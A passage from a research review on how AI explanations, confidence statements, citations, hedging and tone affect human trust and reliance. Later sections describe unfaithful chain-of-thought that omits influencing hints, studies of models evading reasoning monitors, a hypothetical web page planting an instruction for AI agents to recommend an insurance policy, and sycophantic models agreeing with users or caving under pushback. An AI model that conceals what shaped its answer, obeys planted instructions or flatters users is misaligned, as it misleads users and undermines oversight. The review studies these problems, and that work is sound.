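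Both kinds of explanation helped people make correct decisions, although neither significantly changed how often they followed the robot. If the robot was wrong equally often in each group, the averages imply that confidence statements increased acceptance of correct verdicts from about 78 to 96 per cent and reduced acceptance of wrong ones from about 57 to 28 per cent. These are rough estimates, partly because people who had to start again made extra decisions. The two changes affected overall compliance in opposite directions, so it changed much less than the share of correct decisions.

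Confidence statements helped because the robot was usually less confident when it was wrong. If the camera detected no gunmen but the microphone picked up hostile conversation, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence. A robot whose sensors all failed in the same way might have been wrong with high confidence, and its confidence statements would then have misled people.

With either kind of explanation, people trusted the faulty robot almost as much as others trusted the perfect one, whose average ratings ranged from 6.18 to 6.57. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the faulty robot more useful. That is a good reason to value the explanations, but the questions were about the robot's ability, and the explanations did not improve its camera. People who received only confidence statements also felt that they understood the robot's decision-making much better, although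 those statements did not explain how it worked or show that the camera needed replacing.

These explanations worked better than the ones in the camouflaged-soldier experiments described earlier, where learning why an aid might err led students to rely on it too much. Those students were given a general reason beforehand, whereas Wang's participants were given information about each building, which they could use to decide when to ignore the robot. With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference, and people still rejected about 7 to 12 per cent of its verdicts.

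### Cars and the timing of information

A driver may have only seconds to use information about what the car is doing. According to *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, transparency matters for safety when a partly automated car has to hand control back to its driver. In a car that can handle every situation, transparency may matter mainly for comfort and trust. The review describes a study by Jackie Ayoub and colleagues in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when the car clearly showed its limits during takeovers. In another study, poor visibility in fog did not significantly affect drivers' trust, so drivers may not infer a car's limits from driving conditions alone.

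People want explanations more for emergencies and near-crashes than for ordinary driving, but those are the situations where they have the least time to take them in. A warning that the lane markings will soon end gives a driver time to put her hands on the wheel, but a message after the car has swerved can only help her prepare for next time. In one study, explanations of why a car did not do something, such as overtake, improved people's understanding most, but understanding a past manoeuvre better doesn't necessarily help a driver take over faster.

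Some information is most useful when drivers learn it before the journey. In an experiment described in the same review, drivers who had practised with an automated driving system reacted faster to emergencies and had better-calibrated trust than untrained drivers. A trained driver already knows what the car can't do, so a short alert may be enough.

### When more disclosure removed the gain

When people cannot intervene, transparency can affect only how they feel about a decision. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information* (2016), studied students on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient or inaccurate markers. The idea for the study came from a university class in which students complained that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. The students were satisfied when the instructor promised a statistical correction,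 but became upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades.

In the experiment, 103 learners received their final grade in one of three ways. Some saw only the grade, others also read a short description of how the algorithm worked, and a third group read the description and saw their peers' original grades and the adjustments. They answered four questions about how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted learners as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the final grade.

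| | Grade only | Grade and method | Grade, method and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed learners | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Other learners | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners who read the description trusted the system as much as the others did. When they also saw the original grades, they again trusted it less than the others. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide neither too little information nor too much. But the groups were small, and he did not directly compare disappointed learners who saw different versions. If about half of each group was disappointed, a rough calculation from his figures suggests that the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 could be due to chance, while the fall to 2.77 is less likely to be. The description closed the gap partly because other learners who read it gave slightly lower ratings.

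All three groups included disappointed learners, so disappointment explains who reacted to the extra information but not why the original grades reduced trust. Kizilcec proposes that those grades either confused learners or drew their attention from the fair procedure back to the unwelcome result. Learners said they understood the system better when they saw only the description than when they also saw the original grades, which supports the confusion explanation. But disappointed people may blame a poor grade on not understanding the system, and understanding was itself part of the trust score.

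Another possibility is that the original grades exposed a real weakness in peer grading. A learner who sees that one peer gave her essay a high grade and another a low one learns that the process is inconsistent and can reasonably trust it less. If this explanation is right, trust should have fallen most among learners whose peers disagreed widely. Kizilcec did not report that comparison, so confusion, a renewed focus on the result and a real weakness in the grading all remain possible explanations.

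The trust that the description restored may have been partly unwarranted too. The description presented the adjustment as a correction for bias but gave learners no way to check this. But earlier research had found that such adjustments made peer grades 30 per cent more accurate, so learners who had assumed their grade was a simple average had some reason to trust it more after reading the description.

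Another experiment by Wright and colleagues, described by Bhaskara, makes it less likely that the quantity of information is the problem. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent recommended changes of route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third also saw how old that information was. The second group accepted the fewest wrong recommendations. Adding the information's age removed this benefit, although it took one short line and did not increase the workload participants reported.

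The line was probably hard to interpret. An operator who learns that a fog report is an hour old doesn't know whether the fog has cleared. She has a new doubt about the reason that she can't resolve, so she may leave the decision to the agent. This is a form of overload, but shortening the display would not necessarily fix it. She would need a fresher report or some indication of how quickly fog clears in that area.

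### Feeling reassured and knowing when to intervene

The convoy experiment also shows that people's impressions of a display can be a poor guide to its benefit. The group that saw only the reason accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, but it trusted the agent significantly less than the group that also saw the age of the report, and it found the display less usable than either other group did. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a study of another display for directing unmanned vehicles, showing uncertainty seemed to make the display less usable but improved performance.

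Transparency can make people use automation more accurately and also make them more likely to agree with it, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In their experiment, people chose unmanned vehicles for missions with the help of automated advice. Transparency helped them judge when to accept the advice, but information about the automation's confidence did not. Confidence information helped Wang's participants a great deal, perhaps because they couldn't look inside a building before deciding. People who can compare the vehicles themselves may gain less from it.

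In the experiments where extra information clearly improved decisions, it helped people separate good recommendations from bad ones. Mercado's participants could compare the agent's reasons with the commander's wishes, and Wang's could see when the robot's sensors disagreed. Both groups also had an alternative if they rejected the advice, such as choosing the second plan or putting on protective gear. Kizilcec's learners had no such alternative during the experiment, so their answers can show whether the explanation reassured them but not whether it would have helped them correct a bad grade.

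An AI agent tidying an inbox could show a progress bar and a message that it is removing unimportant emails. This might reassure the user, but it wouldn't help her notice that the agent was about to delete her tenancy agreement. A list of the emails it plans to delete would, if it is short enough to read and she sees it before the deletion. To keep the agreement, she also needs to be able to remove items from the list.

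## Experiments on explanations and sources

An AI agent that lists the emails it plans to delete shows its user what will happen. If it adds that the senders haven't written in a year, it gives an explanation, and the user has to decide whether that is a good reason to delete the emails. Many experiments have tested whether such explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In older experiments, people usually answered one question at a time with advice from a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. More recent ones use language models.

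### How far explanations raise trust

People trust systems slightly more when those systems explain themselves. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.174 to 0.218. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The results vary more between studies than chance would explain, and the reported spread implies that the true correlation in a particular setting could be anywhere from about zero to 0.38.

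Most of these studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the analysis focuses on systems that don't generate text, so it provides little evidence about reliance or language models. It is also hard to follow how Atf and Lewis chose the studies. They excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but 30 of the 90 measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, and it is unclear how these produced correlations. They later give the correlation as 0.194, with a slightly different interval, but the link is weak on either figure.

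A correlation with trust also can't show whether people trusted the right advice. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports an experiment on loan decisions in which average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with explanations that people could query. Everyone used two models, one right about 90 per cent of the time and the other about 65 per cent. People accepted even the worse model more readily when they could follow or question its reasoning. The study had only 15 participants, about four for each kind of explanation, so this is very weak evidence. If the pattern is real, explanations raised trust in the less accurate model, where it should have stayed low.

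The maker's reputation may matter more than the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which Vienna residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated its detailed account of the calculations, but trusted it largely because they believed researchers had built it, not a company.

### Confidence scores against explanations

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants guessed first and then decided whether to use a classifier's answer. Half also saw how often the classifier was right about similar people, for instance eight times out of ten.

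People who saw these confidence scores used the classifier's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. People who didn't see them used it about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores therefore improved calibration, but final answers were no more accurate. On average, the classifier was right on 75 per cent of the cases and the participants on 65 per cent. Participants did worse than the classifier even where it was least confident, so knowing that its confidence was low did little to help them answer correctly.

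In a second experiment, a bar chart showed how much each fact had pushed the classifier towards predicting a high or low income. Zhang and colleagues had hoped that mixed bars would warn people about doubtful cases. But people who saw the chart used the classifier's answer about as often as those who didn't, whatever its confidence. Only nine people saw the chart, and Zhang and colleagues compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, so they could easily have missed a useful effect.

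Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a much larger test. They first looked at earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help, and noticed that the AI would have done better without the people:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
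| Guessing incomes (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Experiments in which people and the AI are unevenly matched in accuracy are a poor test of people's judgement, so Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the two were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered 20 questions from a law-school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

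On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88. On all three tasks, the AI helped, but explanations added no significant benefit beyond the confidence score.

On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were easy to spot, which may have taught people to be careful.

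The researchers also tried to improve the explanations by highlighting the evidence for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because they still didn't know which answer was right. For the reviews, one of the researchers also chose the highlights by hand, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either. On the beer reviews, however, 70 per cent of people who saw the hand-picked highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

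### Clear, misleading and empty explanations

One response is that people need to see the whole model, not just a reason for each answer. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), the source of the house-price figures above. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw how much the formula added for each feature, such as a bathroom, while others saw only its estimate.

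People who saw a clear formula with only two features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from noticing how unusual those apartments were.

An explanation can also describe a model's answers accurately but hide what is wrong with the model. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) built a model that used race and gender to recommend who should get bail. They then produced simple rules that matched most of its recommendations without mentioning either, which was possible because other facts about a defendant often correlate with race and gender. People with legal training were nearly ten times as likely to trust the model when they saw these rules as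 when they saw rules that revealed its use of race and gender. Their concern about discrimination was justified, but the rules that omitted race and gender gave them no way to detect it.

Other explanations contain no information. In an experiment that Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978, a researcher asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason and 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed if she gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When she had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none, and both did worse than the real one. The groups were small, and the experiment was about favours, not advice from machines. But it suggests that people examine a reason more closely when they have more to lose by accepting it. The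 study of placebo explanations that Afroogh and colleagues cite, described earlier, measured trust ratings, and people lose almost nothing by giving a system a high rating.

### The cost of checking

The most useful account of these results is that people check advice when they expect checking to be worth the effort. Suppose a correct answer is worth ten pence to a user, the AI is wrong one time in five, and checking would catch every mistake. Checking then gains her two pence per question on average. If she values the effort of checking at five pence, she will sensibly accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that reduces the effort to one penny makes checking worthwhile. An explanation that merely makes her think the AI is wrong one time in fifty discourages checking, because it then seems to gain her only a fifth of a penny.

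Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies with 731 people, participants looked for the exit of a maze while a simulated AI suggested an answer. The researchers varied how hard the mazes were, how hard the explanations were to follow, and how much participants earned for correct answers. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. In easier mazes they made little difference, since people could easily find the exit themselves. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more.

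In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help people outperform an AI only if they let people verify its answer, and that most explanations don't. Mazes are unusually well suited to explanation because finding the way out takes a long time, but checking that a drawn route crosses no walls takes only a moment.

This fits the failures described above fairly well. When an AI calls a book review positive and highlights a sentence praising the plot, the user still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer hated the ending. Bansal and colleagues noticed that people could easily stop at the highlighted sentence. Participants also had little to gain by reading on. The task took about 13 minutes, and the AI was wrong about eight of the 50 reviews. Someone who caught all eight errors would have earned $1.40 more than someone who always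 followed the AI. Zhang's participants were worse off because they had no way to find out a stranger's income. The people who read Lakkaraju and Bastani's rules couldn't check for discrimination either.

The house-price experiments are a harder test of the account. The formula was simple, yet seeing it made people worse at catching mistakes. Defenders of the account can say that reading the formula used up attention and so made checking harder instead of easier. That may be true, but the account is hard to refute if any failure can be put down to hidden effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly answered this worry by measuring how much people valued different explanations. A stricter test would be to measure how long people take to verify an answer with each kind of explanation, then use those times to predict which explanations reduce overreliance.

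Designers can also get people to put more effort into evaluating an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These delays reduced overreliance, even though the explanations were no easier to check.

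People who enjoy demanding thought gained more from the delays than people who don't, so the design was least helpful to the users least inclined to check. People also disliked the versions that helped them most. An office that processes hundreds of cases a day would lose time to the delay on every case, including the many where the AI is right. It would make more sense to slow people down only when the AI's confidence is low or a mistake would be serious, provided that its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

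The explanations that researchers usually test may be the least likely to help. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study in which Robert Hoffman sorted 34 explainable systems from 2019 to 2021 into seven categories, ranging from pointing out surface features, through showing examples of failure, to letting users explore and adapt the system. Most systems fell into the lower categories or were not interactive. Poor results with highlighted words are therefore weak evidence against explanations that show people where a system fails.

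### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people without one, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. If people could reliably tell good advice from bad, they would do better with an AI than either would alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

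Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner alone at making decisions, but tended to do better at creating content. The combination usually outperformed both partners when the person was better at the task than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also recognise bad advice about it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so many of their AI systems were far weaker than current ones. With better systems, people would be the stronger partner on fewer tasks.

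Experts working with language models can still beat this average. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always picking the better of the two suggestions would have scored 77.6 per cent.

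The teams made their worst mistakes when an agent agreed with them. When a team's first answer was wrong and one agent had given the same answer, the team rejected the other agent's correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time. The teams seem to have treated agreement as independent confirmation. Language models often learn from similar data and can share misconceptions, so matching answers from two models may be little better evidence than an answer from one.

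Teams also had to decide whether to let an agent answer other questions without consulting them. They could not see its answers or reasons beforehand, so they went mainly by its recent record. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing their agents at some point than they would have by leaving them on throughout. Together, the teams gained 79 per cent of what someone with perfect foresight could have gained, although they made only 9 per cent of these decisions at the ideal moment. They delegated fairly well without explanations, but they had quick, public feedback on every answer. Users of an agent that handles their paperwork may wait months to learn that it made a mistake.

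### Explanations written by language models

Unlike a classifier's highlighted words, a language model's explanation can read like an expert's. Users may take its length as a sign of quality. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

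This is a particularly clear case of unwarranted trust, because the extra text changed people's confidence without helping them judge the answer. Companies may also have an incentive to add such text if customers prefer answers that sound thorough. But a longer explanation can still be useful, because it can include the step where the reasoning goes wrong, and a user who reads closely may find it.

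Koch also describes a study by Moritz von Zahn and colleagues (2025) in which explanations helped people judge their own abilities and delegate better. The explanations helped when they showed how the person's reasoning differed from the model's. If a doctor has based a diagnosis on a patient's age and sees that the model relied on a blood test, she learns what she may have overlooked. A paragraph that supports the model's conclusion without addressing her reasoning helps her less.

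Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) compared three features of language models' answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They watched people think aloud while using a model to answer factual questions, then ran an experiment with 308 other people. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, much as explanations had with Bansal's classifiers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

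Users can easily detect contradictions, since they need no outside knowledge to see that a river cannot be both 300 and 500 kilometres long. A company that trains its model to write more consistently could therefore remove this warning sign without making the answers more accurate. Users would then have to depend more on sources.

### What sources add

A source should make an answer easier to check, because the user can open it instead of searching for one, but it helps only if she opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

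Comparing people who checked the sources with those who didn't may exaggerate the effect of checking, because people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to open the source. The result for random citations doesn't have this problem. It shows that citations, like empty explanations, can raise trust without supporting what the chatbot wrote.

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which eight graduate students compared explanations of electrical engineering from AI and from people. The students said that citations would overcome their reluctance to trust AI over human experts. But they already used AI a great deal despite distrusting it, because it was available at night and wouldn't judge them for asking. Eight students from one field can't show whether this is typical, but if it is, adding citations may change what students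 say about a chatbot more than how often they use it.

In the trivia tournaments, the researchers measured 57 features of the agents' explanations and tested which ones predicted that an answer was correct and which predicted that a team would choose it. The agent's understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76 per cent accuracy, and the coherence of its reasoning did so with 72 per cent. The teams' choices depended more on whether the explanation contained quotations (70 per cent) and how closely its wording resembled the question's (66 per cent). Only one of the leading features, grounding the answer in specific evidence, predicted both correctness and the teams' choices.

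When explanations cited specific clues from the question, teams gave up wrong answers 12 per cent more often. The teams already had the clues, so checking them took seconds. But the researchers did not vary the explanations, and agents may have cited clues more often on questions they could answer well. To separate the effect of citing clues from the effect of better answers, the researchers would need to show some teams the cited clues and hide them from others on the same questions.

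When players gave reasons for their decisions during the game, they rarely mentioned explanations (4.4 per cent of decisions) or confidence scores (2.2 per cent). Decisions based on confidence scores were right only 52.3 per cent of the time. The agents came from different developers, and a score of 90 per cent from one did not mean the same as 90 per cent from another. A user who consults several AI agents therefore can't assume that their scores are comparable. Zhang's participants, by contrast, had only one classifier, whose confidence matched its accuracy well.

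### Telling people about limits in advance

Makers can also explain a system's weaknesses before people use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, tested this with five groups of participants. One group saw no examples of the AI's predictions beforehand. Three others saw confident examples, doubtful ones, and one of each, respectively. The last group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the AI's prediction.

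Learning about this weakness had a small and inconsistent effect. It changed how people rated individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but not their overall trust in the AI once the researchers accounted for differences between people. Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst made no difference. People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

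The study concludes that the cases people saw mattered more than the information they received beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the distance between people's ratings of individual predictions and the AI's actual performance, compared with about 3 per cent for the information. Part of that difference arises because the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the distance would vary between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. The two shares were nearly equal for the ratings themselves, with the set accounting for 6.4 per cent of the variation and the information for a further 5.4 per cent.

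The experiment was also a hard test for this kind of warning. Knowing that blurring can change a prediction helps only if users can tell when a photograph is blurred enough to do so. And participants didn't learn which predictions were correct, so they had little chance to find out when to doubt the AI.

### Whether shown reasoning is the real reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show this reasoning to users. It looks like the best explanation available, because it comes before the answer and seems to produce it. If the reasoning does produce the answer, a user who reads it can have what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how the system reaches its decisions.

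The reasoning a model gives may not include everything that influenced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this with models that are now obsolete. They gave the models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern.

Later models, trained to reason at length, did somewhat better but still often left out what had influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning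 mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of openness.

Models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues gave models tasks they could not do without writing out the steps, which made it much harder for the models to hide what they were doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, likewise found that longer reasoning generally made a model's misbehaviour easier to detect. Written reasoning is therefore more informative when a task is hard enough to require it than when a model is responding to simple influences such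 as flattery or a suggestive remark.

When a model writes out its own reasoning, later steps can depend on earlier ones, so the reasoning can help determine the answer, unlike an explanation from a second, simpler model. Researchers can test this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Ordinary users see only one finished text, so they usually can't tell whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

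A model's stated reasoning can help users judge an answer even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer. A valid proof shows that a theorem is true, whatever caused the model to write it. In the trivia tournaments, coherent reasoning was a fairly good sign that an answer was correct, although nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful. Users who can check the steps can therefore base their trust on the argument and ignore where it came from.

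Checking an agent's stated reasons doesn't always show the user what caused its recommendation. Suppose she asks an AI agent to choose travel insurance, and it recommends a policy after a sensible comparison of price and cover, both of which she can check in the policy. The insurer's web page may also have contained a line telling AI agents to recommend that policy, and the agent's reasoning may not mention it. To find out whether the line mattered, someone would have to run the agent again without it and see whether the recommendation changed.

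## Experiments on user experience: tone, confidence, human likeness and control

An AI agent can recommend the same travel insurance confidently or hesitantly. It can praise the user's choice of destination, speak in a friendly voice, or wait for her approval before it pays. Any of these may change how much she trusts the recommendation, even though they don't affect the quality of the policy.

Some of these features carry information about competence. For example, users can learn when to check an agent's answers if it writes "I'm not sure" mostly when it is wrong, but not if it writes the phrase at random. Most of the experiments below hold competence fixed and vary only the agent's manner, so any extra trust they produce is unwarranted. They show how strongly manner affects trust, but usually not how much the same feature would help users if it reflected competence.

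### Expressed confidence

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68 per cent of answers that began "I would answer it's", although that phrase gives almost no indication of confidence. Users may therefore take an answer as fairly confident when it expresses no doubt. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

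Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how expressions of uncertainty affect people's decisions. They gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could search the web.

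| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Thought the AI trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wanted to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. They also made people less willing to use the AI, but no less likely to call it trustworthy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects on agreement and accuracy, and those effects could be due to chance. People with no AI still answered most accurately, probably because they searched the web themselves. They did so for about 93 per cent of their answers, compared with 19 per cent among people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

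The two kinds of hedge may have had different effects because people interpreted them differently. When the researchers asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21 per cent of the first-person group blamed the system's limits, compared with 7 per cent of the impersonal group. "It's not clear" suggests that the question is hard for everyone, which gives readers less reason to look elsewhere for an answer.

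Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no sign that an answer was wrong. Hedging still helped overall because the system was wrong so often that almost any extra caution was useful. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 33 to 48 per cent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95 to 83 per cent when the AI was right. If the effects were the same with a system that was right nine times in ten, random impersonal hedges would lower people's accuracy by about nine percentage points, and first-person hedges by about two. A maker that adds doubt to every answer of a good system could therefore make its users less accurate.

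Accurate hedges mostly avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Marissa Radensky and colleagues with a conversational music recommender, in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance. Mark Steyvers and colleagues rewrote a language model's explanations to vary how sure they sounded. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

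Expressing doubt doesn't always make a system less appealing, either. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Zhengtao Xu, Tianqi Song and Yi-Chieh Lee had 156 people play a word-guessing game with an AI's help. Players trusted the AI most and did best when it expressed moderate uncertainty. These experiments used different tasks and wordings, so they don't replicate Kim and colleagues' result exactly. Microsoft suggests that designers use first-person hedging to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and that companies should test them with their own users. This is good advice because so much depends on the phrase and on the system's accuracy.

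### Agreement and flattery

Flattery is about the user, unlike hedging, which at least seems to give information about the answer. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a language model's tendency to agree with people too readily, praise them or avoid challenging them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 language models posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases.

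They then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people who got the sycophantic version rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. They also thought themselves more in the right, by two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and one point in the real ones, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

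It can be reasonable to trust someone more for agreeing with you. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure that she was right to skip her cousin's wedding. She thinks a model is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right nine times in ten, or a useless one, who is right half the time. A good judge would agree with her 74 per cent of the time and a useless one 50 per cent. If the model agrees, she should raise her estimate that it is a good judge from 50 to about 60 per cent. But if the model agrees with everyone, its agreement is no evidence that it judges well, and she can't tell from a single conversation whether it would also agree with her cousin.

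Sycophancy can reduce trust when people can check the answers. In *Flattering to Deceive*, María Victoria Carro (2024) had people answer factual questions using either standard ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic. Those who used the sycophantic version trusted it less and were less likely to keep using it when they had the choice. Sycophancy gains more trust in personal disagreements, such as one with a cousin, probably because there is no correct answer to check against.

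More flattery doesn't bring ever more trust, either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the last left it as it was. They first put the versions through standard tests, with these results for three of them:

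| | Told to be accurate | No special instructions | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the view a user had stated | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy when a user kept pushing back | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get comments on emails they had written. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version in each study, small improvements in ratings could have gone undetected, but the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, so more sycophancy may have had little room to raise ratings.

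These users could not see most of what made the accurate version better. They were discussing opinions or polishing emails, not challenging the model on facts, so they had no reason to notice that the sycophantic version would almost always give way when challenged. The accurate version did not visibly help them, since their final emails were no better and they changed their opinions no more often. People who discussed policy with it were more likely to become less confident in their views, which may be a benefit, but one that few people would appreciate.

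In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read about personal and workplace conflicts and rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from the critical replies to the neutral or supportive ones, then fell once the replies became flattering. In most conditions, people also found the flattering replies less warm. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, because their sycophantic model took people's side about as often as commercial models did, without gushing. People seem to discount flattery they can recognise, so plain agreement is the greater risk to calibration because it is harder to recognise as flattery.

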